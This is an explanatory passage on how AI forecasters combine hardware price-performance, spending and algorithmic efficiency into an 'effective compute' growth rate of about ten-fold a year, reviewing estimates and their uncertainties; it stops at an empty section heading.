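# Effective compute: multiplying hardware, spending and algorithmic gains into one growth rate

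## What is effective compute, and where does the figure of ten-fold a year come from?

Effective compute is the amount of computation that goes into an AI system, adjusted for how well the system's methods use it. AI forecasters adopted it to put two improvements on one scale. Developers train their models on far more hardware than they did ten years ago, and newer methods get more out of every operation. In several widely read forecasts, effective compute grows about ten-fold a year. The forecasters get this figure by multiplying yearly growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms.

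### Training, inference and the FLOP

Current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good values of those weights. A computer feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by a lighter stage, post-training, that adapts the model to its uses. Training also takes data and human labour, but forecasters count chip time.

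Inference is the use of a model after training. It also requires computation, and lately more of it, because "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Most of the growth figures in this literature are for training.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), reproduces estimates of the compute used to train two OpenAI language models. GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4 (2023) took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, several thousand times as much. These figures are for physical compute, the operations that the chips actually performed.

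The amount of physical compute a developer can buy, measured in FLOP, is its spending in dollars multiplied by price-performance, the FLOP each dollar buys. Price-performance rises when manufacturers make chips faster or cheaper, and spending rises when companies buy more of them.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe than spending or hardware performance, which are listed on invoices and chip data sheets. To measure it, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and compare how much physical compute the methods of different years need to reach it. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Better training data can also reduce the compute needed, which is why an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the term "software progress" instead.

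### The definition, with an example

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over an older method, called the reference algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute, using methods that need only a quarter of the computation that last year's methods needed for the same test scores. With last year's methods as the reference, its effective compute is four times as large, or 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is how many operations the laboratory would have needed to train an equally good model with last year's methods.

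The same training run would have a larger effective compute if measured against the methods of five years ago. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without a stated reference algorithm, but a growth rate doesn't need one as long as the yearly gains multiply to give the total gain.

There is an assumption in the definition too. In the Epoch AI essay the author draws capability as a line that rises with training compute. A better algorithm moves the line to the left, because the same capability now costs less. Multiplying physical compute by a single number presumes that the line moves by the same factor everywhere, for small training runs and for enormous ones, so that the old and new lines are parallel. The author calls this picture oversimplified. Granting it for the moment, the whole quantity comes apart into three:

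effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

When quantities are multiplied together, their growth factors multiply too, so the ten-fold figure is the product of the yearly growth factors for hardware, spending and algorithms.

### One and a half times two and a half times three

The clearest published version of the calculation is in a footnote to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026. The report discusses how AI might develop from human-level general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI), which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Estimating how fast this could happen requires a growth rate for computation.

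For price-performance, the authors use 1.5× a year, a pace they trace back six decades to the era of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). For investment in computing hardware, they use 2.5× a year, based on the last decade. Together these give 3.75× a year, which the authors check against independent observations that the largest training runs have grown about 4× a year. For algorithms, they use 3× a year. The longest-running evidence for algorithmic progress comes from image recognition, where researchers have tracked the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. Multiplying the three rates gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the authors round down to 10 and call a conservative estimate.

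Logarithms make the calculation easier to check because they turn multiplication into addition. An increase of 1 in the base-10 logarithm is a ten-fold rise, or one order of magnitude.

| Factor | Growth a year | Logarithm (base 10) | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 0.18 | 7.6× | 58× |
| Spending | 2.5× | 0.40 | 98× | 9,500× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 243× | 59,000× |
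| Product | 11.25× | 1.05 | 180,000× | 32 billion× |
| Product, rounded down | 10× | 1.00 | 100,000× | 10 billion× |

Hardware price-performance, which has sixty years of data behind it, supplies only about a sixth of the growth (0.18 out of 1.05). Spending supplies 38% and algorithms 45%, but the data for each cover only roughly a decade. Most of the ten-fold yearly growth therefore comes from sources other than the hardware improvement associated with Moore's law. At this pace, hardware alone would take almost six years to produce the growth that all three factors together produce in one.

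The table also shows how a small rounding compounds. Rounding yearly growth down from 11.25-fold to 10-fold cuts the total after ten years by more than two thirds.

The same goes for errors. Genewein and colleagues say that every factor is considerably uncertain, Moore's law perhaps least, that the uncertainties compound, and that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller. If each of the three factors were overstated by 20%, for example, the true yearly product would be 6.5 instead of 11.25, which is still rapid growth, but the estimate of total growth over ten years would be 237 times too high.

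The algorithmic input is similarly imprecise. The paper describes algorithmic gains in image recognition as running at about twice the rate of Moore's law, which it gives as 3× a year. But doubling a rate of 1.5× a year, with compounding, gives 2.25×. The product would then be 8.4, and ten-fold would be rounded up rather than down. The paper also cites newer work that puts the algorithmic factor near 6×, which would raise the product to 22.5, and it places ten-fold towards the low end of published estimates. It seems fair to read the figure as roughly one order of magnitude a year, with some doubt about even the first digit.

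The authors use this rate to project growth by a factor of 1,000 by the end of this decade and by a factor of 10 billion over ten years. They explicitly make the ten-year figure conditional on the trends of the last decade holding for another one.

### How forecasters came to multiply the three

The practice goes back at least to Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), known as the "biological anchors" report. Cotra wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, using biological quantities such as the computation in a human brain as yardsticks. The answers spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She then asked when somebody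 could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, improving algorithms and a rising willingness to spend. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the report's median date as about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. She lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but could not do so for a transformative system that nobody had yet built. The argument was reasonable, and it turned out to matter more than the model's biological assumptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the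 model's inputs with later measurements. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up well, but algorithmic efficiency had grown about 3× a year rather than the model's 1.3×, and effective compute as a whole had grown 10.7× a year rather than 3.6×.

Over a decade, 1.3× a year compounds to 14-fold and 3× a year to 59,000-fold. The retrospective's author concludes that correcting this single input would have brought the forecast very close to the dates that people now discuss, some twenty years earlier than Cotra's. He or she also cites a rerun, with measured rates, of a successor model by Tom Davidson, which moved its date for AGI to 2030. None of this proves that the new dates are right, since AGI has not arrived to settle the matter. It does show which number was carrying the forecast. (The retrospective's comparison has a fourth factor as well, the length of training runs: a developer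 can get more physical compute from the same chips by keeping them busy for longer. Cotra left it out, and so does the DeepMind calculation.)

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy used effective compute to measure AI capability. His best guess was that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute than one able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Growth of ten-fold a year would close that gap in four years, while Cotra's 3.6× a year would take a little over seven.

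In the same year, Epoch AI expressed this product as a formula in a forecasting model based on what it calls the Direct Approach. For each future year, the model multiplies investment in the largest training run by FLOP per dollar and by accumulated algorithmic gains. It counts transformative AI as achievable once the result exceeds a requirement that Epoch AI derives from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. The model starts in 2023 with a $61 million training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

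From there, Epoch AI projects that spending will rise by 146% to 246% a year (a growth factor of about 2.5 to 3.5). It has algorithms improving by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, before an adjustment for how well progress in computer vision carries over to other systems. Together, these two factors multiply to between 6 and 9. Epoch AI gives no single rate for hardware; it extrapolates the speed of the best chips and adds gains from specialisation, up to a limit. It also caps spending on any training run at a small share of world output and limits how far algorithms can improve. The resulting median date was 2029, which Epoch AI asked readers not to take as the authors' considered view.

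The inputs were not settled even then. Epoch AI had raised its estimate of spending growth in October 2023, but the technical appendix still lists the older estimate, which averages 63% a year.

Two later and more widely read texts arrive at ten-fold with only two factors because they begin from total training compute, which already reflects both spending and the price-performance of chips. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2×) a year. He adds the two, a procedure he calls "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude), and gets one order of magnitude, or ten-fold, a year. To forecast how capable models will be by the end of 2027, he projects about five orders of magnitude of growth over the four years after GPT-4, roughly as much as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He therefore calls it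 strikingly plausible that models will by then do the work of an AI researcher.

However, the two rates alone give only four orders of magnitude in four years. The fifth requires a computing cluster at the upper end of what he thought plausible. He also left a third kind of progress out of the sum. This was "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He thought these gains were as large as the others but could not put them on the same scale.

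In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) multiply 4.5× a year for training compute by 3× for algorithms. The product is 13.5×, which they give as "over 10x". They then add improvements made after pre-training, using an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic of a further 3× a year, and arrive at more than 30×. The headline figure can therefore change by a factor of three depending on what counts as an algorithmic improvement, even if everyone agrees on the measurements. Unlike the earlier work, theirs was a forecast of the total research effort that AI systems could supply, made to argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress within a decade.

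Combining hardware and spending lets researchers estimate the compute of a training run without knowing what anyone paid for it. But the distinction matters for extrapolation, because price-performance can keep rising for as long as engineers keep improving chips, while spending must eventually stop outgrowing the economy. Aschenbrenner separates the two in an addendum, where he treats this decade's rapid rise as largely a one-time gain, because budgets approach what companies and economies can bear, chips become fully specialised for AI, and the supply of new researchers working on algorithms grows more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower growth. Taking limits on electricity into account, they estimate that training compute could grow another 10,000-fold over the coming decade and algorithmic efficiency 1,000-fold, provided that AI does not begin to accelerate its own improvement.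 The combined gain would be ten million-fold, or about 5× a year.

This is a thousand times less than the 10 billion that DeepMind researchers get by extending the trend. The two groups agree almost exactly about the current rate but disagree about how long the three factors will keep growing. "Ten-fold a year" describes the recent past, and applying it to the next ten years requires a separate argument.

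Estimates of effective compute also differ in which spending they include. Epoch AI uses the cost of the year's largest training run, while Genewein and colleagues use total investment in computing hardware and refer to aggregate effective compute. These two measures of spending could grow at quite different rates, for instance if companies used a larger share of their chips for inference.

### What has to be true for the figure to hold

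Anyone who relies on the ten-fold rate has three questions to settle. The first is whether it is valid to multiply the factors together. If an improvement cuts the compute needed by a factor of three in a small training run and a factor of twenty in a large one, there is no single number by which to multiply physical compute. And if two of the factors include the same improvement, the product counts it twice.

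The factors may also not be independent. Money that buys chips also buys the experiments researchers use to find better algorithms. A forecaster who extends each trend separately may therefore be treating one trend as three. If so, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress.

There is at least a partial precedent outside AI for measuring a technology's progress by multiplying factors in this way. According to the study that Cotra relied on, software for a class of optimisation problems (mixed integer programs) halved its solving time on fixed hardware about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a rate of 1.9× a year. This provides an algorithmic factor but no spending term.

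## How fast is each factor growing, and how uncertain is the product?

Recent hardware measurements closely match the 1.5× a year that Genewein and colleagues used for price-performance. Spending on AI computing grows by 1.7× to 4× a year, depending on whose spending a forecaster counts. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is far less certain. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the error bars on published estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

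### Computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, a growth factor of 1.49. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. The researchers took 24 kinds of chip, among them Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and estimated how many of each the makers sold in every quarter. They then divided the combined performance of the chips sold by what the buyers paid, after inflation:

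performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Because the sums run over actual sales, an excellent chip that few people buy hardly moves the average. At the end of 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, but most of the money went to Nvidia, which charges a higher margin. (The comparison also flatters Google and Amazon somewhat, since it prices their chips near what they pay to have them made.)

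The 1.49 is the slope of a line fitted to twelve quarters of uneven growth. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. From the first quarter to the last, it rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold in about nine years, or 49% a year, which matches the fitted line. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a lower historical rate of about 30%.

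The measure also differs from FLOP per dollar in using peak speeds from data sheets, which real workloads seldom reach, and prices for the chip or module alone, without the rest of the server. And it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no gain. Developers who switch to shorter numbers therefore see their FLOP per dollar grow by more than 49%. Without the correction for inflation, the rate is 45%, which is the one to use if the spending figure isn't corrected for inflation either.

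### Whose spending?

According to the November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the cost of training runs is rising 3.5× a year. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that lead data centre construction, has grown at a steadier 70% a year, or 1.7×. The 2.5× in the DeepMind calculation is in the middle of this range, and a forecaster could defend any figure in the range by specifying whose budget it describes.

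Some of these budgets are hard to combine with chip prices, though. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and their bills cover research and serving customers as well as training. Rents don't necessarily follow the price-performance of new chips. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of a rented chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, as the two companies competed for scarce capacity. Multiplying Anthropic's 4× growth in spending by the 1.49× gain in price-performance gives six-fold growth in computation, which may be more than the company received.

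Counting the chips avoids the problem. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Based on the likely mix of chips, Epoch AI estimates that this was equivalent to about 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023), or growth of around 4× a year. It estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. The most recent yearly figure in its November 2026 findings is lower, at 2.6×, which is close to the 2.5× one would expect from multiplying growth in the hyperscalers' budgets (1.7×) by the improvement in chips (1.49×).

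The same findings show much faster growth, 4.6× in a year, in the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. This figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips, both of which limit how fast a model can run. Counting only operations therefore understates how much hardware has recently improved for inference.

OpenAI's compute can grow faster than the world's only while other companies still hold a share it can take. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow no faster than the industry, and sustaining 4× annual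 growth would require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. The author thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Checking hardware and spending against the largest training runs

The DeepMind factors for hardware and spending multiply to 3.75× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4× to 6×. The gap matters because, over five years, 3.75× compounds to about 740-fold and 5× to about 3,100-fold.

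Most of it comes from longer training runs, which the DeepMind calculation leaves out. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), and multiplying 3.75 by 1.4 gives 5.25. Better utilisation (running chips closer to their peak speed) may add a little. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by 1.1× a year, but it had data for only 22 models and left the effect out of its breakdown. Including it would bring the product to 5.8, which is still inside the interval.

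This works because the 2.5× is growth in hardware investment. If the spending figure is instead the cost of a training run, it already includes duration, since longer runs cost more. The calculation is then 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, again close to the measured 5×, and multiplying by 1.4 as well would count duration twice.

The measured growth rate depends on which models and years are included. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute on simulated games, from its long-run trend. Including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also saw growth slow once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP, perhaps because developers then needed large dedicated clusters, though it is not confident of that explanation.

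The growth rate is also uncertain because developers rarely publish the training compute of individual models. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released 28 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Between the two releases, the compute of the largest runs grew almost 6× a year if the lowest estimate for GPT-4 in *Situational Awareness* is right, or 3× a year if the highest is.

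Growth may already be slowing. Ho says in the February essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Developers also have economic reasons to avoid training runs longer than about nine months, a length Epoch AI expects them to reach around 2027 on the current trend. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, though developers could make up the difference with more chips.

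### Algorithms: following the compute needed for a fixed score

The most direct measurements compare the training compute of models from different years that reached the same score. A common estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The compute fell almost six-fold in 21 months, or about 2.8× a year. The lowest and highest estimates for GPT-4 would give 1.6× and 4.1× a year.

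Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach because, with more than two models, the researcher draws a line through them and reads off its slope. It assumes very little about how compute and capability are related. Its weakness is that few models with known compute reach any given score, so each line is drawn from a handful of points.

Some of the results are absurd. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold efficiency gain in one month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

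To get a yearly rate, the researcher raises the measured ratio to a power, which is larger the closer together the models were released. If the estimate of one model's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly rate is off by a factor of 1.4 for models released two years apart and by a factor of 4,096 for models released a month apart. The same calculation magnifies small differences between developers. xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did, in which case the comparison has almost nothing to do with a month of progress.

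The most thorough recent use of this approach is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher fitted a separate line to the models that set a new low for compute. The median slope was a 16× fall in compute a year, and an average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line was almost 60×.

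The lines behind these two numbers have slopes ranging from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest rests on six models that appeared within seven months of 2025. It drops by a factor of roughly 300 over that time, which becomes far larger when converted to a yearly rate. It also starts with Grok 3, another model on which xAI used a great deal of compute. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish compute figures, so the first model on a line may not have been the one that used the least compute at the time, and starting from an inefficient model exaggerates later gains. When Scher reran the analysis without the most suspicious models, the median stayed at 16× but the weighted average fell to 44×, which is a fair reason to prefer the median.

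### Algorithms: a scaling law with a time trend

The other approach fits an equation to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, spanning 2012 to 2023. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The starting point was a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

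L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A bigger model shrinks the middle term and more data shrinks the last one.

The equation contains no dates. To let algorithms improve, the authors assumed that each passing year has the same effect as multiplying the size of the model and its data by some constant. With t as the number of years since a reference date, the law becomes

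L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bt)

A model from a later year reaches a lower loss with the same N and D, and the constants a and b set how much lower. It is as if the data had grown at a continuous rate of b/β a year and the model at a/α. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the two rates add up to the growth of effective compute from algorithms, and it doubles every

T = ln 2 ÷ (a/α + b/β)

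years. The fit gave 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. In growth factors this is 2.7× a year, between 1.8× and 6.3×. Forecasters usually round it up to 3×, which seems harmless but triples the total after ten years.

The authors tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave 7.8 months, so the central estimate hardly depends on the version chosen. The interval does depend on it, and the pooled one runs from 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to growth of 256× to 1.6× a year. Using less data also widened the interval. When the authors kept only the models that did not use the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the central estimate was still 8.8 months, but the interval included the possibility that algorithms were getting worse.

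One reason is that researchers adopted better methods in the same years in which they scaled up, and statistics alone can't easily separate two causes that rise together. The equation also assumes that an algorithmic gain is equally large at every scale, and versions without that assumption fitted almost as well. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, but the gains observed between actual models were all below 10,000-fold.

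Most forecasts still use this estimate as their historical starting point. It covers only pre-training and stops before the reasoning models of 2024. The paper also tested whether progress had sped up during the period. Splitting the data at the start of 2017 showed a marked acceleration, but splitting it at other years showed little, so the paper concluded that the evidence for an acceleration was weak.

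### When developers choose their compute to suit their algorithms

The fitted equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, because it lets algorithms improve only with the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, for example, or either having better ones than a university. Random differences in algorithm quality would only add noise, but the estimate of algorithmic progress would be biased if developers chose how much data and compute to use based on how good their algorithms are, as any sensible company would after a few small experiments.

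To see the effect, Whitfill simplifies the law by making the model infinitely large and dropping E, so that only the data term remains. In logarithms,

ln L = ln B − β ln D − bt − βε

where ε is the amount by which a developer's algorithms are better than usual for the year. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If companies with better algorithms also use more data, the data get credit for part of what the algorithms did. The estimate of β comes out too high and the rate of progress, b/β, too low. If companies with better algorithms use less data, because they can win without it, β comes out too low and progress looks faster than it was.

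Both patterns are plausible. A company with a strong engineering team may well have large datasets and clever methods, while a company that is comfortably ahead has less reason to pay for a bigger run. To judge which way the bias goes, Whitfill compares Ho and colleagues' estimate of β, about 0.04, with results from controlled experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the amount of data, which give about 0.37. If the whole difference is bias, Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is about nine times too high.

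If the continuous growth rate is nine times too high, the corrected yearly growth factor is the ninth root of the original. Algorithms would have improved by 1.12× a year, or 12%, instead of 2.7×. The product of the three factors would then have grown only slightly faster than physical compute.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and gives reasons for caution, chiefly that the experiments and the historical data could differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the size of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, but the estimate can be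 biased by a factor of two or three in either direction without extreme assumptions.

Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of work that was partly Ho's own. But a rate as low as 12% a year is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and scores far higher on MMLU. Based on how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models, Epoch AI estimates that this improvement is equivalent to algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year. One pair of models is weak evidence about the average rate, but at 12% a year, five years of progress would have been worth less than a doubling of compute.

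Researchers could settle the matter by training models with old and new methods at amounts of compute they choose, so that no company's business strategy affects the result. This is expensive at the scale of current models, so most estimates still rely on models that companies happened to train.

### Later estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduce the problem without removing it. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. Then they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

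C = k · ln F + b

C is capability and F is the training compute. The constant k is the gain from more compute, and b (a different b from the one in the scaling law) is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k uses only families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so better algorithms within a family cannot be mistaken for the effect of more compute. That estimate was then used to calculate b for every other model. At the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a year.

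There were only three such families, with four models in each. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 gave values of k near 0.2 and rates of 4× to 5× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20×. A lower k raises the estimated rate in two ways. It attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms, and it makes each unit of that improvement equivalent to more compute. The authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, so their range runs from 1× to 50×.

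Ho's February essay for Epoch AI collects these results and another statistical estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. It also gives Ho's own best guess for all of training, including post-training.

| Estimate | Year | Method | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2024 | Scaling law with a time trend | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
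| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Capability index against compute | 6× | 1× to 50× (across model families) |
| Scher, for MIRI | 2025 | Compute for a fixed score, then judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 2026 | Judgement from all of the above | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The central estimates differ by up to a factor of seven, but every interval in the table includes all values from 2× to 6× a year. The intervals have also widened. After updating its data, Epoch AI gives the 2024 study a range of 1.5× to 64×, though the central estimate is still about 3×. An average of the rows would not be more reliable, because the studies share much of their data and several researchers, and Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all of them.

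Part of the rise from 3× to 10× comes from post-training, which the 2024 study left out entirely and later ones partly capture. According to one estimate in Ho's list, training models to reason step by step gave roughly a tenfold saving in compute on hard science and mathematics questions. Too few developers publish their post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Some of the rise could also be illusory because developers tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, though Ho expects this effect to be modest.

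There is good reason to doubt the higher figures. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year its methods should be about a million times as efficient. The two don't look that different as algorithms, and Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from improvements that help more in larger runs. Ho is confident in growth of "several times a year" because different methods all allow for it, but says the precise figure of 10× could change from day to day.

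### Carrying the uncertainty through

If hardware improves 1.49× a year, spending grows 2.5× and algorithms improve 10×, as Ho estimates, effective compute grows about 37× a year. With the 2024 study's estimate of 2.7× for algorithms, it grows 10×. The familiar ten-fold figure therefore combines today's growth in hardware and spending with the pre-training progress of 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates of algorithmic progress imply a figure several times higher.

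It is very unclear how much higher the product is. Even if the hardware and spending factors, which multiply to 3.7, are exactly right, Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× for algorithmic gains gives a product anywhere from about 7× to 190×.

Adding the uncertainties in hardware and spending to the uncertainty in algorithms barely changes the result. The logarithms of the factors add, so if their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the width of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. Measured from the centre to the edge of an 80% range in base-10 logarithms, the width is 0.03 for hardware and 0.70 for algorithms. Spending has no published interval, but using the spread from the hyperscalers' 1.7× to Anthropic's 4× as an illustration gives 0.19. The total width is then 0.72, hardly more than the 0.70 for algorithms alone.

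| Factor | Growth a year | Logarithm (base 10) | 80% range | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.4× to 1.6× | 0.2% |
| Spending | 2.5× | 0.40 | 1.7× to 4× | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× | 1.00 | 2× to 50× | 93% |
| Product | 37× | 1.57 | 7× to 200× | 100% |

Researchers would have to narrow the algorithmic factor to between 6.5× and 15× before uncertainty about spending contributed as much to the uncertainty in the product. Better data on chip prices would not visibly reduce that uncertainty.

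Dates vary less than growth rates, because the time needed to close a gap depends on the logarithm of the rate. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between partial and full automation of cognitive tasks closes in four years at 10× a year, about 1.8 years at 190×, and a little under five years at 7×. Even if algorithms improve by only 12% a year, as in Whitfill's first-pass correction, physical compute supplies most of the growth and the gap closes in about six and a half years. But this holds only if spending keeps growing at 2.5× a year throughout.

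## When is it legitimate to multiply the three rates?

A company that spends $100 million on training at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gets 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody needs evidence for this multiplication. The dollars cancel and leave a number of operations, so

spending × price-performance = physical compute

is true by definition. Because it holds every year, the two growth factors multiply exactly, whatever made them move, provided that both describe the same purchases. Anyone who doubts the result can count the chips.

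Researchers can't measure effective compute directly, because it describes a hypothetical training run. They infer it by comparing old and new methods, often at a different scale. Multiplying by that estimate is legitimate only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size.

### A precedent in economics

Economists have long multiplied an input by technology in a similar way. In the textbook model of economic growth, output Y depends on capital K and on "effective labour", which is the number of workers L multiplied by the level of technology A:

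Y = F(K, A × L)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the workforce. This is a strong assumption because it means that a new technique multiplies the effective workforce by the same factor in a workshop as in a large factory. An assembly line makes a thousand workers much more productive but barely helps three, so no single value of A describes it.

Economists also model technology as multiplying total output, which they call Hicks-neutral progress. Ho and colleagues included a version of this among their equations for language models, in which the entire loss shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. It predicted the results of models left out of the fit about as well as their preferred equation did. Shrinking the loss this way is equivalent to multiplying compute as long as loss falls as a fixed power of compute, because a given percentage reduction in loss then always corresponds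 to the same multiple of compute. The equivalence no longer holds when a new method changes the power.

Economists usually estimate A as a residual, the growth left over after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* similarly describes algorithmic progress as "the remainder after compute". If a forecaster models the effect of compute incorrectly, the error ends up in the remainder and looks like better algorithms.

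### The equal-exponent condition

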